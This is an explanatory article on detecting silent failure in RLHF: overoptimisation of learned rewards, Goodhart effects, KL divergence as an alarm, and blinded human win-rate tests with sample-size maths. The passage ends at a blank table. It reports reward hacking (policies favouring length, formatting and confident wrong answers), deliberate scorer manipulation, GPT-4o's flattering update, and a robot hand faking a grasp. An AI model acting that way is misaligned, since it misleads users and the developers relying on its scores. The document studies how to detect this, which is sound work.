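# Detecting silent failure in reinforcement learning from human feedback

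## How preference training works and what makes a failure silent

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. Developers show people pairs of responses and ask which is better, train a second network to predict their choices, and then train the language model to produce responses that the second network scores highly. The method suits qualities such as helpfulness or tone, which are hard to write down as a rule but which most people recognise when comparing two responses. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard recipe in 2022, and the launch of ChatGPT late that year made the method widely known. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a chat model.

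This training optimizes a score that stands in for what people want. A language model's score can rise while its responses get worse for the people who read them, and the developers' usual charts may not reveal the problem. Researchers have proposed many tests for such silent failures, and these apply at different points in the training process.

### The training pipeline

A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers train it to answer questions through supervised fine-tuning, using written examples of questions with good answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that InstructGPT's recipe used roughly 10,000 of these examples. The fine-tuned model usually serves as the reference model, a fixed baseline for measuring how far later training has moved the model.

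The fine-tuned model then produces two responses to the same prompt, and a rater marks one as better, often on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Training commonly keeps only which response the rater preferred, not by how much. The rating is also relative, so both responses may be wrong.

From these comparisons developers fit a reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. The Bradley–Terry formula, a standard model of paired comparisons, turns two such numbers into a probability. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$,

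$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose someone asks what 10,000 dollars will be worth after ten years at 5% interest, compounded yearly. Response A has a bold heading and a tidy year-by-year table, and firmly concludes that the answer is 15,000 dollars. Response B gives the correct answer, about 16,289 dollars, in one plain line. A is wrong because it adds 500 dollars a year and leaves out the interest on the interest. If the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and $\sigma(1.5) \approx 0.82$, so the model predicts that raters would choose A about 82% of the time. Scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same prediction because it depends only on the difference, so a developer can learn nothing from the absolute level of a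 learned reward by itself.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to reduce the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all comparisons. In the savings example, this loss is 0.20 if the rater chose A and 1.70 if the rater chose B, so fitting to a choice of B pushes the two scores strongly towards each other.

In the last stage the language model, now called the policy, produces responses to a fresh set of prompts, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The objective is

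$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the expected learned reward. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, as measured by KL divergence, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. To compute the KL divergence, take the log of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, and average it over the policy's own responses.

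How much protection the charge gives depends heavily on that price. Lambert derives the policy that maximises the objective exactly: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. The odds of A against B therefore grow by a factor of $e^{1.5/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$ the factor is about 4.5. With $\beta = 0.1$ it is about 3.3 million, and a moderate lean in the learned reward has become a near certainty in the policy. (A real run takes a limited number of steps and may stop well short of this optimum.)

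Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparison pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen response against that of the rejected one, each relative to the reference model. The policy then defines an implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's. This reward can reflect the raters' mistakes just as an explicit reward can.

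### Three quantities and two errors

In this process, "what people prefer" can mean three different things. True preference is what people would choose with enough time, information and expertise. Rater judgement is what raters or users record with the time and knowledge they have. The learned reward is the number that the reward model outputs. Reward-model error is the gap between the learned reward and rater judgement, and rater error is the gap between rater judgement and true preference.

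Some invented figures for the savings question show the difference. Of 100 raters with a minute each, 70 choose A because the table looks thorough and nobody redoes the sum. Of 100 people with a calculator and the compounding formula, 5 choose A. The reward model predicts that 82 of the 100 raters would choose A. The 12 points between 82 and 70 are reward-model error, and the 65 points between 70 and 5 are rater error. More comparisons from the same hurried raters might eliminate the reward-model error but would not reduce the rater error, since a reward model that matched those raters perfectly would still favour the wrong answer. The two errors can also offset each other. If the reward model had predicted 40, improving its fit to the raters would have made the policy worse by moving the prediction towards 70.

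Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, treat the gap between the true objective and the proxy reward as a single quantity. They list authoritative tone and formatting among the features that optimisation exploits because raters often approved of them. A single gap is enough to explain why training goes wrong, but detection requires separating the reward model's errors from the raters' errors, because a test that compares the reward model with raters cannot show where the raters are mistaken.

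Formatting is a particularly awkward feature because raters often have good reason to prefer it. Under the rater guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of human comparisons, responses made more readable by paragraphs, lists or tables should generally win, and correctness is a separate matter. A rater who follows both rules will reject answer A, but one who has time only to judge readability, which takes no checking, will not. The reward model is trained only on the final choice.

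Researchers can measure a reward model's error when they can compare its scores with raters' own judgements. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a group at Cambridge, Stanford and other universities asked 87 people to compare two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer used personal details about the participant and the other did not. When participants had a clear favourite, ready-made reward models picked it 58.8% of the time on average, compared with 72.8% for a scorer the researchers fitted to this kind of judgement. Personalisation is an unusual test for a general reward model, so results on it are weak evidence of accuracy elsewhere. However, the automatic scorers the group tested also favoured the personalised answers substantially more often than the participants did, and optimisation can amplify an error in one direction in a way that it cannot amplify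 random noise spread evenly over all responses.

### The trouble with "true preference"

The savings question has a right answer, so the informed choice is easy to imagine, but many prompts have no right answer. People also disagree, change their minds, and sometimes have no opinion until they have to give one on a form.

In the same study, ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). Their choice stayed the same in 73.9% of cases they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those marked "slightly better". A repeat verdict of "about the same" counts as a change here, so the share of choices that reversed may be below 32%. The sample is also very small, but if the pattern holds more widely, a fair share of the slight preferences in a training set would change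 if the same people judged again a few days later.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, go further and argue that some ratings record no preference at all. They draw on decades of survey research in which people asked the same political question months apart gave nearly unrelated answers. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from two datasets of human ratings of AI, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This is good evidence that the choice of raters matters, but weaker evidence about which verdicts were right, because a rater can be consistently mistaken, for example by always picking the answer with a table. They also grant that raters probably do hold stable preferences where one response is clearly better.

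Raters sometimes disagree because the question is ambiguous. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, and each may answer consistently. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that timing also matters, because raters judge a response before anyone has acted on it, and people may endorse a different response once they have seen how the advice turned out. This argument is about how the data are collected and does not show how often the two judgements differ.

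True preference, defined above as what people would choose with enough time, information and expertise, is an idealisation that nobody observes directly. The alternative definitions are worse for finding faults. If rater judgement counts as the truth, raters cannot be wrong and answer A is a success. Wang and colleagues define the true objective as what developers actually want, which suits a theory of training but would make a flattering model a success for any company that wanted flattery. Researchers can approximate the ideal by giving people more of what the definition requires, such as an answer key, an hour instead of a minute, or news of what happened next. Where well-informed people still disagree, as they will about poems and politics, true preference is a spread of opinion, and a decline means that a smaller share of informed people would choose the new policy's responses over the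 old one's.

### Visible and silent failures

Many training failures are easy to notice. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model scores those tokens highly. Anyone who reads a sample of the output will notice this repetition, just as they would notice gibberish. When a training setup is badly broken, benchmark scores that normally hardly move can fall by 10 to 20 points.

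In Lambert's other example, a policy drifts towards long, confident-sounding responses that score well without being more helpful. Nothing crashes, and the samples read well. If these responses are also wrong more often, people able to check them would prefer the earlier model. Such a fall in true preference is a silent failure if none of the measurements in use detects it. A silent failure isn't necessarily undetectable, because a team can change what it measures. For example, adding compound-interest questions to the test suite reveals the savings failure without changing the policy.

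Most teams watch some version of five measurements.

| Measurement | What it measures | What happens as answer A becomes more common |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | How well the reward model, or the policy itself in DPO, reproduces the raters' recorded choices | Stays low if raters chose answers like A |
| Learned reward | The average score of the policy's current responses | Rises |
| KL divergence | How far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's | Rises, as it might for an improvement of the same size |
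| Benchmark scores | Success on a fixed set of tasks under a fixed way of marking | Nothing, unless a task involves compound interest |
| User ratings | Satisfaction at the moment of rating, among the users who rate | Improve, unless users check the sum |

Loss and learned reward both depend on the raters' choices, so neither is an independent check on rater error. In DPO, a widening gap between chosen and rejected responses can also mislead, because the policy may be making both less probable, with the rejected one falling faster. Lambert notes that the practical effect of this is not well understood. KL divergence is useful mainly for detecting extremes, since a very large value can point to a bug.

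Benchmarks come closest to an outside check because many have answers that don't depend on anyone's preferences. But they cover only the tasks they contain, and many can no longer distinguish good models from slightly worse ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29, meaning that the leading models' scores bunch together. Noise also hides small changes. When the developers of the open model Olmo 3 repeated their evaluations, scores on the science test GPQA had a standard deviation of 1.48 points, compared with 0.22 on the general-knowledge test MMLU. In a single run, a real one-point decline on GPQA would be hard to tell from chance.

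User ratings come from the people the model is for, but they are made under much the same conditions as the original raters' judgements. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026), a position paper, argues that judgements made within a single session give too much weight to smooth conversation and immediate comfort, and too little to how things go later. An April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which flattered users to an extreme degree, is an example of behaviour that favours immediate comfort.

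All five measurements can therefore look as healthy when true preference is falling as when training has worked. Lambert considers some overoptimisation unavoidable with a learned reward, meaning that training continues past the point where a rising reward still brings better outputs, yet he credits RLHF with much of what makes chat models useful. Wang and colleagues regard reward hacking as a structural problem but accept that high scores track real quality early in training. An imperfect reward model thus does not prove that a particular run has gone wrong. Each run has to be measured to find out whether the learned reward has stopped tracking true preference, and after how much training.

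## How the learned reward rises while quality falls

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, then optimised a series of policies against one reward model with increasing strength. Human raters compared each policy's summaries with summaries that people had written. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, the reward model predicted further improvement but raters liked the summaries less, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' choices. Quality peaked sooner and at a lower level when the policies were optimised for ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary.

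Each point on such a curve requires a new batch of human comparisons, and neighbouring policies differ so little that a detailed curve requires a great many. Researchers therefore needed a cheaper substitute for the raters to study how the turning point depends on the reward model, the data and the training method.

### The gold-reward experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of human raters. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its score, the gold reward, as the ground truth. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold reward as better. They held back 10% of the pairs for testing and trained smaller reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised policies against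 these smaller models, known as proxies, so the gold reward influenced each policy only through its proxy. Finally, they scored the resulting responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

They used two optimisation methods. Best-of-n draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. This doesn't change the model's weights, but the selection amounts to a new policy, whose KL divergence from the original is $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm that changes the weights in small steps.

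Both methods produced the same general shape: the gold reward rose, peaked and fell while the learned reward kept climbing. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward with

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The starting policy scores zero. $\alpha$ describes the early gain, and $\beta$ describes how quickly further optimisation erodes it. The evidence for the best-of-n formula is unusually good, because the researchers chose it using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed its prediction at $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula is less certain, and it probably fails for very small amounts of training because its slope is infinite at $d = 0$.

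As an illustration for best-of-n, suppose that $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.2$, and the learned reward is $1.25d$.

| Responses drawn ($n$) | KL divergence | $d$ | Learned reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.69 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 2.38 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 3.12 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 3.95 | 1.16 |

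The gold reward peaks at 1.25 when $d = \alpha / 2\beta = 2.5$, which corresponds to about $n = 1{,}400$. By $n = 60{,}000$ it has fallen to about 1.16, slightly below its level at $n = 100$, although the learned reward is two-thirds higher than it was there. The learned reward rises in a straight line with $d$ through the peak, so a team watching it would see no reason to stop. The straight line is a simplification. Gao and colleagues found that the real best-of-n proxy scores bent slightly downwards and that a linear fit worked poorly.

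The two formulas need separate coefficients. Reusing $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ in the reinforcement learning formula would put the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1} \approx 55$, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 3,000.

Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards and a gentler decline. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same ones four times made no difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher level than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but surprisingly, the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

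In *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course, Lambert distinguishes this pattern, called overoptimisation, from overfitting. An overfitted model improves on its training examples but gets worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy earns more of the learned reward on new prompts as well as old ones, so checking the learned reward on held-out prompts does not reveal the problem.

### Why KL divergence is a poor alarm

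A team without a gold reward can compute $d$ but cannot derive a safe limit on KL divergence, because the formulas require $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and estimating those requires the gold reward. If $\beta$ in the example were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the peak would move from a KL divergence of 6.25 to 25, so a run at 10 would still be improving instead of past its peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies how the permitted divergence should depend on the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.

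KL divergence also measures how far a policy has moved from the reference model, but not whether it has improved. Suppose the reference model answers the savings question correctly half the time. A policy that is right 90% of the time and one that is wrong 90% of the time both have a KL divergence of 0.37 from it. Some changes, such as a switch between two equally good phrasings, increase the divergence without affecting either reward.

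A small KL divergence can also mislead, because it is an average over prompts. For example, the reference model might give a harmful response to a certain kind of question 1% of the time, while the trained policy gives it every time. The divergence on those questions is $\log 100 \approx 4.6$, but if they make up one prompt in a thousand, they add less than 0.005 to the average. Gao and colleagues note more generally that a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

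How to interpret a given KL divergence also depends on the training method. Best-of-n stays close to the original model, and its KL divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of $n$. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, each step starts from the policy that the last step produced, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Lambert estimates that reinforcement learning produces about ten times more KL divergence than best-of-n, so a KL limit that works for one method is a poor guide for the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the learned reward instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

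In this experiment, policies trained with different KL penalties in the training objective had the same gold reward whenever they had the same KL divergence. A heavier penalty therefore had much the same effect as stopping the run early. The penalty did raise the *learned* reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the learned and gold rewards. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

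Training systems also estimate the KL term from a limited number of samples and clip it, so the value they use differs from the exact quantity in the theory (*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, 2026).

KL divergence is still useful when the method stays fixed. Gao and colleagues found smooth trends within each method, so a team that has located the peak of one run by other means can reasonably use the KL divergence at that peak as a first guess for where a closely similar run will peak. The team needs to check the guess again after any change to the reward model or its data.

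### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Gao and colleagues used an existing classification to separate several ways this can happen.

The simplest is regressional Goodhart, in which the learned reward equals the gold reward plus random noise. Selecting the highest score then partly selects for lucky noise. Let $X$ be the gold reward and $Z$ independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among responses whose learned reward is $c$, the average gold reward is

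$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = c] = c \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the gold reward has a variance of 4 and the noise a variance of 1, the ratio is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, and each extra point of learned reward brings 0.8 points of gold reward on average. More noise lowers the ratio but can't make it negative. Under these assumptions, quality rises less than the learned reward but keeps rising, so this kind of noise can't explain a fall in quality.

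On the worked curve, the learned reward at $n = 60{,}000$ is 3.95. A ratio of 0.8 would give a gold reward of 3.16, but the actual gold reward is 1.16, a further loss of 2.00. Gao and colleagues attribute most of this further loss, the part governed by $\beta$, to extremal Goodhart. Optimisation leads the policy to produce responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, where features no longer relate to quality as they did in that data. For instance, longer answers may always have been better in the comparisons, so the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than anyone would want.

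In causal Goodhart, the rewarded feature correlates with good responses but doesn't make them good. For example, long answers may be popular because they are informative, but padding an answer makes it longer without adding information. In the experiment, this would look much like noise. Adversarial Goodhart, where a policy deliberately manipulates its scorer, would look different, but Gao and colleagues judged their GPT-3 models too weak to do this. They warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

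Quality can also fall without any unfamiliar responses. The calculation above assumed normally distributed noise, where very large errors are extremely rare. They are more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, whose tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any target average reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target while staying within the limit.

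Suppose that, before training, the chance of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$ for any $t$ greater than 1. If the trained policy behaves as before 99% of the time and gives a response scoring above 1,000 the other 1%, the average reward rises by about 15 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. If it instead gives a response scoring above one million once in 100,000 times, the average reward again rises by about 15 points, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. If the enormous scores come from error, practically every response is only as good as it was before training. The average reward and the KL divergence would both look excellent, but a plot of individual rewards would reveal a few absurdly high scores.

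The proof shows that such policies exist but does not show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the KL penalty can bring arbitrarily large gains in true quality. They examined two open reward models to see which case applies. Rewards for 16,000 text samples from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. They also ran a computer search for high-scoring strings. Using the best string it found in 1% of responses would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. A test on random strings of tokens was ambiguous. The evidence favours light tails for these two models, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible responses and the results are not direct evidence about other reward models.

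Light-tailed errors should not cause the fall in quality seen in Gao's experiment if they are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason for the fall is that they are not independent. In their example, the learned reward is accurate for excellent and terrible responses but varies widely for mediocre ones. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but the very highest scores still go almost entirely to mediocre responses that happened to receive a large positive error. Selecting more strongly for learned reward therefore makes the chosen responses worse.

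A different penalty might limit the damage from heavy tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a related measure that restricts how much weight a policy can shift to extreme rewards. The paper proves that this keeps the reward from inflating without limit for a broad class of tails. The new penalty does not protect against a reward model that consistently favours the wrong feature by a moderate amount.

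### Direct preference methods

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether direct preference optimisation (DPO) leads to overoptimisation even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They also tested two close relatives, IPO and SLiC. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation task, at seven penalty strengths each, and measured how often GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones.

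Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a loose penalty usually did best after a quarter of the data and got worse during the rest of a single pass. The smallest model got worse almost immediately. IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the chosen and rejected responses, declined less, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline.

Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well when win rates replaced the gold reward. A quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the data support a rise and fall in win rate more strongly than they support any particular equation.

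The training measurements were not useful as warnings. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on the comparisons was clearly related to the win rate. Falling probabilities for the preferred responses were no more useful, though they can look alarming, because the probabilities fell both while the model was improving and later while it was getting worse.

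Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the comparisons, which leave the policy's behaviour on all other responses largely undetermined. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses and two recorded comparisons, with one rater preferring the first response to the second and another preferring the second to the first. DPO's loss is lowest when the policy gives those two responses equal probability. The loss is the same whether each gets half the probability or both get almost none and nearly all of it goes to the third response, which no rater has seen. In a slightly larger artificial task, all three methods moved substantial probability to responses outside the data.

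Length was the most obvious shortcut for the weaker models, as it is elsewhere in preference training. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the decline, so a team that controls for length has dealt with only one of the features a policy can exploit.

### Retraining the reward model

If quality falls because the policy has moved away from the reward model's training data, collecting comparisons on the policy's new responses should help. In iterated RLHF, developers do this repeatedly, retraining the reward model and then the policy in each round. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that splitting the same total distance $d$ equally among $k$ rounds should raise the final gold reward by $\beta d \log k$, assuming that the coefficients stay the same and that distances add up across rounds. Each additional round helps less, with the second adding $0.69\,\beta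 d$ and the fourth adding $0.29\,\beta d$.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the experiment without those assumptions. They used a 410-million-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and trained for four rounds. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the gold reward stayed positive even at high divergence, and the gap between learned and gold reward had narrowed. Most methods gained little after the third round, and every variant still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

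Training each new reward model on the pooled comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from the supervised model in each round was the most reliable choice. When the researchers continued from the previous round's policy, it often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation, even with a better reward model, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

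Average scores also hid part of the remaining problem. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of learned and gold rewards, and the two moved apart again at high KL divergence in every round. The models were small, so gains may level off at a different round in larger ones.

Other researchers make the training objective more cautious instead of changing the data. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, allow for a range of plausible errors in the learned reward and minimise how far the policy could fall short of the best policy under any of them. Their method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.20 for PPO and 1.27 for GRPO, a newer reinforcement learning algorithm. A more pessimistic method, which optimises for the lowest reward that the errors could imply, reached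 only 0.79, so too much caution can lower peak quality. Developers still have to find the peak without the gold reward, which is not available in a real run.

### The gold reward is itself a model

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't capture a second source of overoptimisation, which is that labels may differ from what people actually want. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A fall in the gold reward shows that the proxy doesn't match the gold model, and this mismatch corresponds to reward-model error in an ordinary run. The experiment can't detect rater error because it treats the gold model as correct by definition.

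If the gold model had learned from the hurried raters in the savings example, the learned reward and the gold reward would both rise as the policy gave the wrong answer more often. The same limitation applies to the iterated experiments and, in a different form, to GPT-4's judgements of the summaries. Stiennon and colleagues used real raters, so their curve shows that the raters' own assessments fell, but it would not reflect any faults the raters overlooked.

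The gap may be larger in practice than in these experiments. Gao and colleagues note that reward models tend to resemble one another, so a proxy may agree with a gold model more closely than it would with people.

The gold model made a mistake on one of the paper's prompts, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten responses, best-of-n picked "A sponge", which is the right answer and had a learned reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. With 100 responses, it picked a description of a tornado, which had a learned reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34, a clear reward-model error. With 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, which had a learned reward of 0.95 and a gold reward of 0.55. Both models scored the pothole above the sponge, so checking one against the other would count the wrong answer as an improvement.

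## Fresh human comparisons of the current model's outputs

Both models in the riddle example scored the pothole above the sponge, but a person comparing the two answers would probably pick the sponge. The most direct check on a training run is therefore to show people the policy's latest responses next to those of an earlier version and ask which they prefer. The comparisons used to train the reward model can't replace this check, because they cover responses from before reinforcement learning changed the policy.

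The test has five steps:

1. Sample prompts from real user requests, leaving out any that the policy trained on.
2. For each prompt, draw one response from the current checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) and one from an earlier checkpoint, using the same sampling settings.
3. Show each pair to a rater without revealing which checkpoint wrote which response, and put the current one on the left in a random half of the pairs.
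4. Count how often raters choose the current checkpoint's response. This share is the observed win rate.
5. Score the same pairs with the reward model, turn each difference in score into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, and average the probabilities. This average is the predicted win rate.

The last step should convert each score difference to a probability before averaging, because the order changes the result. If the current response scores 4 points higher on one prompt and 2 points lower on another, the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.12, and the predicted win rate is their average, 55%. Averaging the score differences first would give 1 point and a misleading win rate of 73%.

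Small lapses in blinding can bias the result. Chatbot Arena, a public website later renamed LMArena and now Arena, collects many votes between pairs of anonymous models. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count towards the rankings only if users cast them before seeing the models' names. In March 2026 the site began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these votes favoured the response on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Randomly assigning responses to the left or right spreads the first bias evenly over both checkpoints. The second bias suggests that a conversation written by the earlier checkpoint could give that checkpoint an advantage.

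### Predicted and observed win rates along a run

A team can repeat the test during training and plot both win rates against training steps. The invented figures below compare each checkpoint with the model at the start of the run.

| Training step | Predicted win rate | Observed win rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 58% | 57% | 1 |
| 400 | 66% | 63% | 3 |
| 600 | 73% | 66% | 7 |
| 800 | 79% | 65% | 14 |
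| 1,000 | 84% | 61% | 23 |

The predicted win rate keeps rising while the observed win rate flattens and then falls, like the gold reward in Gao's experiment. Both rates describe the same pairs of responses, and the predicted rate is the reward model's estimate of what raters will choose. Apart from sampling error, the gap between them is therefore the reward model's error on the responses the policy now produces.

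A less serious cause of a widening gap, which the team should rule out, is a reward model that ranks responses correctly but exaggerates every difference. Its predictions would then overshoot more and more as the policy improves. To check for this, the team can convert each win rate $p$ to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and divide the observed value by the predicted one. If the exaggeration is constant, the ratio stays roughly constant. In the table the ratio falls from 0.87 at step 200 to 0.27 at step 1,000, so the reward model is increasingly rewarding things that raters do not value.

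The choice of comparison model also matters. At step 1,000 the policy still beats the starting model 61% of the time, and a team that made only this comparison might release it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the same figures imply it would win only about 45% of comparisons with the step-600 checkpoint. Detecting this decline would take about 700 ratings if raters compared the two checkpoints directly, but about 2,900 if the team inferred it from each checkpoint's results against the starting model.

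Arena has published a comparison of predicted and observed votes for AutoEval, a service it launched on 30 July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*. Arena trained a reward model on its users' votes through April 2026, then used it to vote on models released later. The resulting scores ranked the new models almost exactly as live votes did, with a correlation above 0.98. For pairs more than 10 points apart on Arena's scale, the reward model picked the better one over 90% of the time. On the usual chess-rating scale, a 10-point lead corresponds to a win rate of only 51.4%.

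This is the company's own result, but it shows that a reward model can closely predict human votes on models that were not in its training data. However, the test did not involve training a policy against the reward model, which is when a large gap between its predictions and human votes is most likely.

### How many comparisons the test needs

Suppose a team wants to know whether the current checkpoint is worse than the previous one. It uses a two-sided 5% test, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the checkpoints are equally good. It also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real decline of a chosen size. If $\delta$ is the distance of the win rate from 50%, written as a fraction, the number of independent comparisons is approximately

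$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{\delta^2} = \frac{1.96}{\delta^2}.$$

The 1.96 inside the bracket comes from the 5% test, the 0.84 comes from the 80% power, and 0.25 is the variance of a single comparison when the win rate is near 50%. Detecting a win rate of 45% requires 784 comparisons, and detecting 48% requires 4,900. Detecting 49% requires 19,600, because halving the difference from 50% quadruples the sample needed.

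Published comparisons are often too small to detect modest declines. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* collected 12,190 blind votes on models tuned with different reward models. Each pair of models received about 190 votes, enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. Each model took part in about 2,000 comparisons overall, enough to detect a difference of about 3 points between it and the other models combined.

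The gap between predicted and observed win rates is often easier to detect than a decline in the observed win rate. At step 800 in the table, the observed win rate has fallen one point since step 600, and confirming this in a direct comparison would take about 16,000 ratings. Detecting the 14-point gap between prediction and observation at the same step takes only about 75. The gap shows that the learned reward is no longer a reliable guide to what raters prefer, although it doesn't show that the policy has become worse.

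A team that tests its accumulating ratings five times, at equal intervals and at the 5% level each time, has about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. Clinical trials have the same problem, and a common solution is the O'Brien–Fleming design, which requires very strong evidence at the early tests and almost the usual standard at the last. With five tests, this design raises the maximum sample size by only about 3% compared with testing once.

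Testing ten checkpoints with separate ratings takes more comparisons. If all ten are as good as their opponents, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Lowering each test's false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% brings the overall rate below 5%, but detecting a 48% win rate then takes about 8,300 comparisons per checkpoint.

Picking the checkpoint with the highest measured win rate also tends to overestimate its quality. If ten checkpoints each have a true win rate of 50% and 1,000 ratings, the highest measured win rate among them will average about 52.4% through luck alone. A team that selects a checkpoint this way needs fresh ratings to estimate its true win rate.

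**Several ratings per prompt.** Ratings of the same pair of responses tend to agree, so an extra rating of the same pair adds less information than a rating of a new pair. If $m$ people rate each pair and their choices have correlation $\rho$, the total number of ratings must grow by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. The next table uses $\rho = 0.4$ and a target win rate of 48%.

| Ratings per pair | Total ratings | Prompts |
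|---|---|---|
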